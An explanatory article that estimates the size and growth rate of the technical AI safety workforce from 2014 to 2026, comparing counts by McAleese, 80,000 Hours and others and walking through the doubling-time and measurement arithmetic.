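# How fast the technical AI safety workforce has grown, compared with molecular biology, early computer science and quantum information

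## What counts as technical AI safety work, and how is a field's growth measured?

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025, this work amounted to about 600 full-time jobs across AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits.

Much technical AI safety work is testing. In an *evaluation*, researchers put a model into a contrived situation and measure what it can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. *Interpretability* research tries to work out how a model's internal computations turn an input into an output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests an exhaustive interpretability analysis as a last check before deployment, to catch a system whose aims differ from those its makers intended, though current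 methods fall far short of providing the confidence such a check would need. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposal, an AI system defends its answer against a copy of itself while a human judges the debate. The hope is that a person who could not have checked the answer alone can still tell whether it held up against the objections.

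Governance work addresses many of the same risks through rules and institutions. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists it separately from technical work, with examples such as liability law, auditing standards, whistleblower protection and international treaties. People who count the field usually classify governance as *non-technical AI safety*, along with strategy and advocacy. Some headline totals combine the technical and non-technical numbers.

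AI safety is harder to separate from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to philosophical arguments about machines far more capable than people, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that deployed systems already cause, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within one community. Some of that gap may come from vocabulary, since both communities study opaque models, but one calls this work transparency and the other calls it interpretability.

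Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly and tend to reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems.

Studies define AI safety work differently. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defines it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning roughly the risk of human extinction or something equally final, which excludes work on AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorts papers into eight clusters of safety and reliability research, including "ethics and bias" and "policy and governance". *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers ten conferences and measures the shares of safety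 and ethics separately. Comparing an early figure from a narrow count with a later one from a broad count would overstate the field's growth.

### Counting people

Governments have long counted researchers, and they use the conventions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, follows it. A *researcher* is a professional who creates new knowledge or manages projects to create it. *R&D personnel* includes researchers and the technicians, managers and clerical staff who directly support the research, but not canteen workers or security guards.

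A *headcount* is the number of people. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to a UN development indicator, defines a *full-time equivalent* (FTE) as the hours people actually spend on research over a period, usually a year, divided by the hours a full-time worker would normally work in that period. If a lab has a doctoral student who works on AI safety full-time, an engineer who spends half the week on it and a professor who spends one day in five on it, the headcount is three and the FTE count is 1.7.

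No statistical office surveys AI safety as a separate field, so the numbers come from enthusiasts who compile their own. They usually make an *organisational count*, listing the organisations, estimating the relevant staff at each from team pages and publications, and adding up the results. McAleese uses "researcher" for research scientists, engineers and analysts, and counts two people who each work 20 hours a week as one. Earlier years often have no count from the time, so enthusiasts use *back-projection*, which estimates past staff numbers from present ones and founding dates. McAleese's model, for example, assumes that each organisation grew linearly from zero staff in its founding year to its 2022 size.

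This imprecision greatly affects estimates of the field's size, but its effect on the growth rate depends on the kind of error. If a count always misses 40% of the people, the first and last figures are too low by the same factor, which cancels when the last is divided by the first. Similarly, a list that includes support staff gives the same growth rate as one that leaves them out, provided the ratio of support staff to researchers stays constant. The growth rate is distorted when coverage changes between counts. FTE and headcount can also give different growth rates. For example, if ten half-time researchers all go full-time, the FTE count doubles but the headcount stays the same.

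The same reasoning applies to *proxy measures*, which are things counted in place of people because records of them exist, such as papers, authors, doctorates and members of a learned society. For older fields there is often nothing else to count. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price was a pioneer of this method. His *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) assumes that the amount a field publishes in a year is proportional to the number of people working in it. Price acknowledged that making a measurement is much easier than it is "to ascertain just what has been measured". Someone has to decide which papers belong to the field and which are good enough to count, and there is an unknown delay between the work and its publication. Price gave every paper equal weight, arguing that this does no damage as long as the mix of important and trivial papers stays about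 the same.

These assumptions are less reliable for AI papers. According to *Whose Safety?*, the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a specialty with a constant share of that conference would have nearly tripled its output. Counting authors is also a risky way to estimate a field's size. Of the 20,690 authors that Roytburg and Miller found on safety and ethics papers, only 4,564 had written two or more. The rest may have been students on one project or specialists from other fields who contributed briefly, and few people would call all of them members of the field.

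### Growth rates and doubling times

The *annual growth rate* is the constant yearly percentage that would carry a count from its first value to its last. If a field has N₀ people at the start and N₁ after t years, then

g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1

A field that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, because each year's percentage applies to a larger number. In an example from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), 100 publications growing at 10% a year become 110 after one year and 121 after two.

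Percentages are hard to feel, so people often convert them into a *doubling time*, the number of years T a quantity takes to double at rate g. Doubling means (1 + g)^T = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Three rates that come up in writing about AI safety's growth are 14%, 21% and 28% a year.

| Annual growth rate | ln(1 + g) | Doubling time | Size after ten years, from 100 |
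|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.131 | 0.693 / 0.131 = 5.3 years | 371 |
| 21% | 0.191 | 0.693 / 0.191 = 3.6 years | 673 |
| 28% | 0.247 | 0.693 / 0.247 = 2.8 years | 1,181 |

The common shortcut for estimating doubling time, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, gives 5.0, 3.3 and 2.5 years here. It works well at low growth rates, but at these rates it gives times that are about a tenth too short.

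A growth rate is also a net figure, so a slow-growing field can be recruiting many people and losing nearly as many. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) suggests that 7% annual growth in science might come from 17% entering and 10% leaving, since most authors who publish one or two papers never publish again.

### Small beginnings

A small field can have a high percentage growth rate after adding only a few people. A new group of five is 50% growth in a field of ten, but less than 1% in a field of 600.

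Small starting numbers also make the growth rate sensitive to how people are counted. A field that grows from 10 people to 100 in ten years grows 26% a year and doubles every 3.0 years. If a broader definition puts the starting number at 20, the rate falls to 17% and the doubling time rises to 4.3 years. If a stricter definition puts it at five, the rate is 35% and the doubling time is 2.3 years. An error of ten people in the final count matters much less, since ending at 110 instead of 100 only raises the rate from 26% to 27%. The result therefore depends most on the earliest years, when nobody was keeping records and it was least clear who belonged to the field. Price had this problem with the mathematical literature on determinants and matrices, where the early total was around ten papers. The points fell on a strikingly regular curve, but Price still judged the sample too small for definite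 conclusions.

*AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), also by 80,000 Hours, says that the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew by 3,000%, from "a few dozen" in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That is a 31-fold rise, or about 54% a year. But "a few dozen" is imprecise. Growth to 1,000 people would average 59% a year from a start of 24 and 46% from a start of 48.

A young field's percentage growth therefore should not be compared with a mature field's. A fairer test is a *same-size comparison*, which measures how long each field took to grow between the same two sizes, say from 100 people to 600, regardless of when that growth happened.

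### Why the curve bends

Exponential growth means that a field's yearly increase is proportional to its current size. This is a natural pattern for a young field, because researchers train students, results attract newcomers, and new groups hire. It can't go on forever, because the supply of people and money is finite. A review of Price's book *Little Science, Big Science* in The New York Review of Books noted that, at the growth rate of the time, the United States would have two scientists for every person within a century.

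The usual alternative is the *S-curve*, or logistic curve. Growth starts out looking exponential, slows as the field nears some ceiling K, and levels off there. In the simplest version, the growth rate at size N is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − N/K). With an initial rate of 28% and a ceiling of 1,000 people, a field of ten people grows at 27.7% a year, which is practically indistinguishable from 28%. At 100 people the rate is 25%, and at 500 it is 14%, which raises the doubling time implied by the current rate from 2.8 years to 5.3. Bornmann and colleagues consider restricted growth more plausible for science than unlimited growth. However, early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is.

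By Price's rule of thumb, the bend lasts about three doubling times, however high the ceiling. On a logistic curve, that is roughly the time it takes to grow from a quarter of the ceiling to three quarters. Science as a whole doubled every 10 to 15 years, so its transition would take 30 to 45 years. A field that doubled every 2.8 years would take eight or nine. Ceilings can move, though. Price expected science to slow down in the most developed countries while growth in developing countries kept the world total doubling.

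Price found that the accumulated number of papers on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, then rose by a roughly constant number each year. Constant yearly output suggests a constant workforce, with new recruits only replacing those who left. Price considered that the bibliography might have become less complete over time, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the field, but he thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation.

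### Why people ask

Much of the interest in the head count comes from an argument about neglect. McAleese's blunt version is that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is, so someone choosing a career or making a grant needs to know how many people already work there. 80,000 Hours compares the number of people working on major AI risks with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The broader idea that early workers find the easier gains is reasonable, though strict proportionality is surely too simple, since a problem that needs a large team may get little from its second researcher. A rough count is enough for the broader argument, because the conclusion hardly changes whether the true number is 500 or 900.

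The growth rate matters for a different dispute, over whether a research field can be built up before the systems its researchers worry about arrive. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours argues that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in funding and staff, and that the field therefore needs more people of every kind. For illustration, if safety grew at 21% a year and the industry at 30%, safety's headcount would rise almost sevenfold in ten years, but its size relative to the industry would fall by about half.

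There is some evidence that deliberate effort helps a field grow. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published case studies of young fields, including bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement, and concluded that obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. In many of these cases philanthropists had set out to grow the field, so the studies are better evidence that it can be done than of how long it takes, which is what people disagree about. Over five years, a field growing 14% a year nearly doubles its workforce, while one growing 28% a year reaches nearly three and a half times its original size.

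## How many people have worked on technical AI safety, from 2014 to 2026?

Published counts of technical AI safety researchers are about a dozen at four employers in late 2016, 277 FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025. The 2022 and 2025 figures are organisational counts by McAleese.

### The first counts, 2014 to 2018

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University did almost all AI safety work. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. Spending across the field rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, paid for much of the new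 university research.

The same analysis gives staff numbers for the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had 0.5 to 1.5, though it is unclear whether that means each or both together. The four employers therefore had between 10 and 14 technical safety researchers. The DeepMind figure is based on anecdotal information about hiring, and the count excludes university grantees and the limited technical work at FHI.

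The spending figures offer a rough check. AI Impacts assumed that a researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. MIRI's budget of $1.75 million works out at $250,000 per research fellow. At those rates, $6.6 million would have paid for 22 to 26 researchers, and some of it went on strategy and outreach. There may have been more people, because university researchers cost less, but the money is unlikely to have paid for a hundred.

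Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later put the number of AI safety researchers in 2017 at about 30. A September 2018 spreadsheet listed 37 researchers with a safety focus, most of them interested in very general AI systems and at PhD level or above. It left out MIRI, whose staff would have raised the total to perhaps 45 or 50. It also listed 38 people who spent only part of their time on safety, who would have added 19 full-time equivalents if they averaged half-time.

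Such counts were difficult even for insiders. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley quickly counted the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers there in 2018, but the count was complicated by new doctoral students who had arrived in August and summer interns who had stayed on.

### Counts for 2020 to 2022

Most of the figures for the next few years are round numbers with little explanation. McAleese's 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collects several of them. A Vox article put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 at about 50, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. In 2022 Todd reached 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. Two forum posts from the same year gave 100 to 200 and about 150.

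McAleese's own count was much more detailed, covering 21 named organisations and research groups, each with a best guess, a 95% range and a note on how reliable the guess is. McAleese preferred staff pages as a source, followed by answers from people who worked there, author counts from safety publications, and LinkedIn. The total was 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558.

That range looks too wide. McAleese added up all the lower bounds to get 99 and all the upper bounds to get 558, so the total could be 99 only if every organisation were at the bottom of its range. If the errors were independent, combining them in the usual way (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) would give a range of about 200 to 375. But they are not entirely independent, because a stricter definition of safety research would lower every estimate. The defensible range is therefore wider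 than 200 to 375 but narrower than 99 to 558.

The largest row by far is "Other", which covers people outside any listed organisation. It has 80 people, with a range of 15 to 150, and makes up more than a quarter of the 2022 total. These are independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. An early version based the number on the forum's authors, but a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent ones worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese then looked up about six months' worth of authors individually.

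### How 80,000 Hours reached 400

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 people to 400. It attributed the change to better estimation rather than growth in the field. The new estimate took about two days of work, compared with three or four hours for the old one.

The new estimate covered researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. It excluded people who were still training for such work, engineers who built general AI systems that safety researchers might use, and anyone whose work reduced the risk only indirectly. 80,000 Hours then made three separate estimates under these rules:

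1. It went through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many of the listed staff at each organisation did relevant work.
2. It adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science, and added a similar allowance for academics in other subjects.
3. It took McAleese's table and moved a few organisations between categories.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs, mean (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs, mean (90% range) |
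|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese, adjusted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 |

To combine three numbers with a *geometric mean*, one multiplies them together and takes the cube root. For the technical estimates,

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

An ordinary average would give 348, because the high figure of 580 raises it more than it raises the geometric mean. The geometric mean suits a quantity that people might misjudge by a factor of two in either direction. For governance and strategy, the geometric mean is 107. Adding the technical estimate gives a total of 419 people, about three quarters of them technical, and 80,000 Hours rounded this total to 400. To combine the ranges, it assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its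 logarithm follows a bell curve, and got a range of 200 to 1,000 people for the total.

McAleese also concluded that the field had about 400 people, but McAleese's table was one of the three inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be. The highest input, 580, is two to three times as high as the others and is the only one that explicitly allowed for academics outside dedicated safety organisations.

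80,000 Hours also multiplied the number of researchers by a typical ratio of support staff to researchers, and estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357.

### The 2025 count

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, repeated the exercise in September 2025 with a new list of organisations. One version of the analysis has 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations, and the other has 604 at 67. McAleese rounds both totals to 600 and gives no range.

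McAleese found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. The final figure for each is an "intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The largest technical entry in the table is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic and Apart Research, which runs research programmes and hackathons, have 40 each. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, has 31, Google DeepMind has 30 and the interpretability company Goodfire has 29. About 240 of the 620 FTEs are at organisations that started in 2023 or later.

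Compared with the 2022 table, the new one includes more university groups and several AI security companies, but has no "Other" row for independent researchers and students. So 277 and 604 are not quite comparable.

Readers raised several problems, including that Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the mistake. It has little effect on the total, since even the larger entry is only about 6% of it.

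An academic who works on technical safety raised the more serious objection that the analysis measures the number of people at AI safety organisations, while a lot of safety research happens in places that do not use that label. McAleese agreed. The table would omit someone who calls themselves a language model researcher and splits their week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. In a 2024 reply to the forum user Vaipan, McAleese had already said that academic safety research had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher.

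Another reader noticed that each new version of the count also raised the figures for earlier years. Perhaps McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the current count was probably missing people too. Judging by the earlier revisions, the reader suggested, the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. That is probably too much to infer, because McAleese had added organisations but had also changed the back-projection method, which raised the early figures without finding anyone new.

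The count also includes some people it shouldn't. The table gives 28 technical FTEs to Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which provide workspaces and run programmes, and not everyone on a safety organisation's team page does research. The academic critic expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly includes, which seems right for universities and large companies.

### Company and government teams

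Outside counts are least reliable for the AI companies. Their staff pages are incomplete, people change teams, and an engineer may work on safety one month and on a product the next. McAleese estimated the size of the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic partly from their research agendas and publications, and looked for groups that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

| Employer | End of 2016 | 2022 (95% range) | 2025 |
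|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 4 | 20 (5 to 60) | 30 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20 (5 to 50) | 15 |
| Anthropic | did not exist | 15 (5 to 40) | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | did not exist | did not exist | 50 |

The apparent fall at OpenAI is not evidence that its safety team shrank, because both numbers are well within the 2022 range. The figure for DeepMind is almost certainly too low. In 2024 the company's safety researchers considered any count from 30 to 50 people defensible for two of its teams, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, depending on where they drew the boundary. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products or on *adversarial robustness*, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. By one count, the teams had grown 39% in 2023 and another 37% by mid-2024. One more year of 37% growth would have brought them to 41 to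 69 people.

By 2026 it was even harder to decide who counted as working on technical AI safety. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Two years earlier, that team did much of the company's frontier safety work, which assesses severe risks from its most capable models and develops safeguards. That work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", and some of the alignment researchers now work closely with the people who build Gemini, Google's main family of models. Counting only the original team would miss most of this expansion, while counting everyone involved would include many people for whom safety is a small part of the job.

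Other companies have far fewer known technical safety staff. McAleese lists five technical safety FTEs at Meta in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Among governments, the UK had the largest technical team in the 2025 table. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at its AI Security Institute, 50 in technical work and 25 in governance. The table counts all 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and all 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as non-technical. This is questionable because both bodies also have technical duties, and reclassifying half of those 60 FTEs would add 5% to the technical total.

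The only Chinese group in the technical table is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2% of the total. A few more Chinese organisations appear in the non-technical table. The academic who criticised the count suggested looking for missing people at Chinese research institutes. One missing institute is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, whose director, Yi Zeng, sat on the review panel for the Future of Life Institute's index. According to that index, safety work at Alibaba Cloud is split between its Qwen team and the company's security team, and Z.ai has some safety research built into its products. Neither company appears in McAleese's table.

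### Estimates in the thousands

Some people close to the field think it is several times larger than McAleese's count. In its profile of power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours says McAleese's combined total of 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. That estimate includes non-technical work and people who do not focus on AI systems that might seek power. When a reader asked how many people work on each type of risk, Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Todd based this on knowing the organisations and did not separate technical from other work. Todd added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, but had not published them.

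Training programmes provide indirect evidence for a larger field. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact has reached over 7,000 people with its courses, and that almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten of them would have taken a course from one organisation that started in 2021, which is hard to believe. Either BlueDot defines an AI safety role broadly, or the field is much larger than 1,100, or both.

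The count also depends on whether it includes research fellows. Kairos and Constellation, which both run fellowships, expect about 2,000 AI safety research fellows to complete training in 2026. If the average fellowship lasted three months, these fellows would add 500 FTEs over the year, nearly as many as McAleese's entire technical count for 2025. Some fellows study policy, and many will have no safety job when the fellowship ends. 80,000 Hours' 2022 rules would have excluded most of them as trainees, whereas McAleese's 2022 table included participants in similar programmes under "Other".

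### The estimates side by side

| Date | Source | Who counts | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | AI Impacts | Technical researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | Conversations and hiring information | 10 to 14 FTEs |
| 2017 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Not explained | About 30 |
| September 2018 | Private spreadsheet | Researchers with a safety focus, without MIRI | List of names | 37, plus 38 part-time |
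| 2020 | Vox | Full-time technical staff | Not explained | About 50 |
| 2021 | Presentation | Full-time technical alignment staff | Not explained | Under 100 |
| 2022 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Ten groups of about ten | About 100 |
| 2022 | Two forum posts | Full-time technical staff | Not explained | 100 to 200; about 150 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Technical FTEs, including independents and some students | Organisational count | 277 (99 to 558) |
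| December 2022 | 80,000 Hours | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | Geometric mean of three estimates | About 400 (200 to 1,000), three quarters technical |
| September 2025 | McAleese | Technical FTEs at safety organisations | Organisational count | 604 or 620 |
| September 2025 | McAleese | Non-technical FTEs | Organisational count | 489 or 500 |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Everyone working on major AI risks | Judgement | "A few thousand" |

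The four estimates for 2022 that cover only technical work range from 100 to 277, mostly because of differences in how thoroughly each person searched and whom they included. Much of the apparent more than fivefold growth from Vox's estimate of 50 for 2020 to McAleese's 277 for 2022 comes from such differences in counting.

People often claim that the field had about a hundred technical researchers in 2016. This number comes from the model in McAleese's 2025 analysis, which uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. The organisations founded in or before 2016 have 108 FTEs in the table, so the model's total for 2016 is 108. DeepMind and OpenAI account for 45 of these, but the estimate from the time gives the two companies about five at most.

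McAleese's 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, gave an estimate of fewer than 50 people for 2016. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI that year. The newer model gave about 50, which McAleese accepted was too high. Given a dozen researchers at the four main employers, an unknown number at universities and Todd's figure of 30 for the following year, 20 to 40 is a much better estimate for 2016 than 100.

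The other claim, that more than a thousand people worked on AI safety by 2025, includes non-technical staff. McAleese's figures add up to about 1,100 people, 500 of whom do non-technical work. 80,000 Hours says in a footnote to its comparison of 2017 with 2025 that "AI safety" covers both kinds of work and that the numbers come from McAleese and Todd. For 2017, however, Todd counted researchers. Going from 30 researchers to 604 technical staff is a 20-fold rise, compared with the 31-fold rise that 80,000 Hours reports. There may well have been a thousand technical researchers in 2025 if one includes the academics, company engineers and Chinese groups that McAleese missed, but then the 2017 figure would have to include such people too.

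## How fast has the number of people grown, and how sure can we be?

Growth from Todd's 30 researchers in 2017 to McAleese's 604 technical FTEs in 2025 would be 46% a year. McAleese's own rate for technical staff is 21% a year. Both rates end at the same 2025 count, so the disagreement is about how many people there were earlier.

### Growth rates from reconstructed histories

McAleese has published two sets of growth rates. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* puts growth from 2000 at about 28% a year for technical staff (doubling every 2.8 years) and about 14% for technical organisations (every 5.3 years). *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which starts in 2010, puts it at 21% a year for staff (doubling every 3.6 years) and 24% for organisations (every 3.2 years).

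The growth rate for organisations probably rose because McAleese searched more thoroughly for the 2025 table. The 2022 analysis listed about 20 technical organisations and predicted 40 by 2029. The 2025 table lists 67 active ones, but it also lists 39 that started in 2022 or earlier, about twice as many as the 2022 analysis listed. Growth is 20% a year if the 2022 count is taken as 39, rather than the 50% implied by the original count of 20.

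The rate for staff fell mainly because McAleese changed how earlier staff numbers are estimated from current ones. For an organisation that started in 2015 and had ten people in 2025, the 2022 model assumes straight-line growth from zero, with one person in 2016, five in 2020 and ten in 2025. That is 29% a year from 2016. The 2025 model assumes that the organisation had ten people all along, so the field grows only when a new organisation opens. This makes the early totals too high and, because the final total is the same either way, the growth rate too low.

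DeepMind is the clearest case. Because the company started in 2010, the 2025 model counts 30 people working on safety there in every year from then on, but AI Impacts found only three or four in 2016. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* reports growth that implies the company's safety teams nearly doubled, from about 16–26 people at the start of 2023 to 30–50 in mid-2024. McAleese's 2022 estimate of 20 falls within the earlier range.

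The 2025 table gives a founding year for every organisation, so we can apply both assumptions to the same data and see how much the choice matters.

| Year | Constant staff | Straight-line growth | Estimates from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 108 | 26 | 10 to 14 at four employers |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | About 50 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 100 to 277 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |
| Annual growth, 2016 to 2025 | 21% | 42% | |
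| Doubling time | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | |

The same table and final total give a growth rate of 21% if each organisation's staff is assumed to stay constant, or 42% if it is assumed to grow in a straight line. The straight-line estimate is much closer to the most plausible figure for 2016, which is 20 to 40 people. For 2022 it looks too low, at less than half of McAleese's count from that year, while the constant-staff estimate looks too high. The true history probably lies between them. McAleese told a reader that a straight line would be inaccurate for an organisation that grows quickly and then levels off, and many small research groups probably grow this way.

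The two versions also differ on whether growth is speeding up, so the table cannot settle the question. With constant staff, the field grows 9% a year from 2016 to 2020, 58% a year from 2020 to 2022, when many of the organisations started, and only 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. With straight-line growth, the rates for the same periods are 29%, 37% and 66%. When one reader thought the 2025 curve was starting to look like an S-curve, McAleese replied that it was only September and that the year's later organisations were still missing. That is true, but a bigger reason for the flattening is that the model assumes no growth at existing organisations. New groups are also hard to find in their first year or two, which flattens the end of the curve further.

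McAleese found that an exponential curve fitted the technical staff totals best, but this is weak evidence of exponential growth. The chart has a point for every year from 2010 to 2025, and all sixteen points come from one count made in 2025 and a list of founding dates. Nobody counted the staff in most of those years.

The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20% below the 604 that McAleese counted that year. Most of the error came from the model's starting point. At 28% growth a year, a curve that reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 230 in 2022, but McAleese had counted 277 people that year. Growing 277 by 28% a year for three years gives 581, within 4% of the 2025 count. This supports the 28% rate, but only modestly, because the 2025 count included more kinds of organisation.

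### Growth between two counts

A simpler method is to ignore the reconstructed years and use only figures that somebody estimated at the time.

| From | To | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 technical FTEs, 2022 (rounded) | 600, 2025 (rounded) | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 277 technical FTEs, 2022 | 604, 2025 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 100 non-technical FTEs, 2022 | 500, 2025 | 71% | 1.3 years |
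| 400 FTEs of both kinds, 2022 | 1,100, 2025 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Todd's 30 researchers, 2017 | Todd's 100, 2022 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Todd's 30 researchers, 2017 | McAleese's 604, 2025 | 46% | 1.8 years |

Rounding alone moves the technical growth rate from 30% to 26%. Including non-technical staff has a much larger effect, raising the rate to 40%, because McAleese's non-technical total grew fivefold in three years. Some of that growth is real, such as the European AI Office, which has 50 FTEs and did not exist in 2022. Some of it reflects a change in who is counted. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six people, did work relevant to the risks of very advanced AI.

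McAleese's figure for non-technical growth, about 30% a year, is hard to interpret because it comes from a straight line fitted to the yearly totals, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. A field that adds 50 people a year grows 50% when it has 100 people and 11% when it has 450.

In a 2024 reply to Vaipan, McAleese applied the 28% growth rate for technical researchers to all 400 people in the field. Three years of growth at that rate gives about 840 people for 2025, well below the later count of 1,100. The technical rate is a poor guide to growth in the combined field, at least as McAleese counts it.

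The 46% in the last row of the table is the most eye-catching growth rate and the least reliable, because it combines two people's counts. Todd's count rises from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022, and McAleese's rises from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025. McAleese's figure for 2022 is nearly three times Todd's, and the 46% rate includes that difference as if it were growth.

Statisticians who have to join two series usually *chain* them, which means multiplying the growth within each series and ignoring the jump between them. Todd's count rose by a factor of 3.33 and McAleese's by 2.18, so

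3.33 × 2.18 ≈ 7.3

A 7.3-fold rise over eight years is 28% a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. This is a much better estimate for 2017 to 2025 than 46%, but it still relies on Todd's very rough figure of 100. If the right number on Todd's definition was 150, the chained rate would be 35%.

### How errors in a count affect the growth rate

McAleese's 95% range for technical staff in 2022 was 99 to 558, which, taken literally, is too wide to establish how fast the field grew. If the field had 558 people in 2022 and 604 in 2025, it grew 3% a year and would take 26 years to double. If it had 99 in 2022, it grew 83% a year and doubled every 14 months.

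These extremes are very unlikely. The narrower range of 200 to 375, which treats the errors as independent, gives growth of 17% to 45% a year, or doubling times of 4.4 to 1.9 years. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, partly because the 2025 count also has errors, and McAleese gives no range for them.

Three years is also a short time over which to measure growth. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives

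ln(1 + g) = (ln N₁ − ln N₀) / t

An error in either count changes the top of this fraction by the same amount however long the period, so dividing by t makes the error matter less over longer periods. If a field really doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, it grew 26% a year, but an early count that was wrong by a factor of two would give either no growth or 59%. If the field instead grew from 30 to 600 in nine years, it grew 39% a year, and the same error would give 29% or 51%. That error is still large, but both estimates are closer to the true rate.

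A longer period therefore helps if the early count is about as good as the late one, but for AI safety it is usually worse. If there were 20 to 40 technical researchers in 2016, which is plausible, growth to 604 works out to 35% to 46% a year. The arithmetic error is smaller than for 2022 to 2025, but the early figures cover a narrower group of people, so this rate has the same fault as the one that starts from Todd's 30.

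### Organisations missing from the counts

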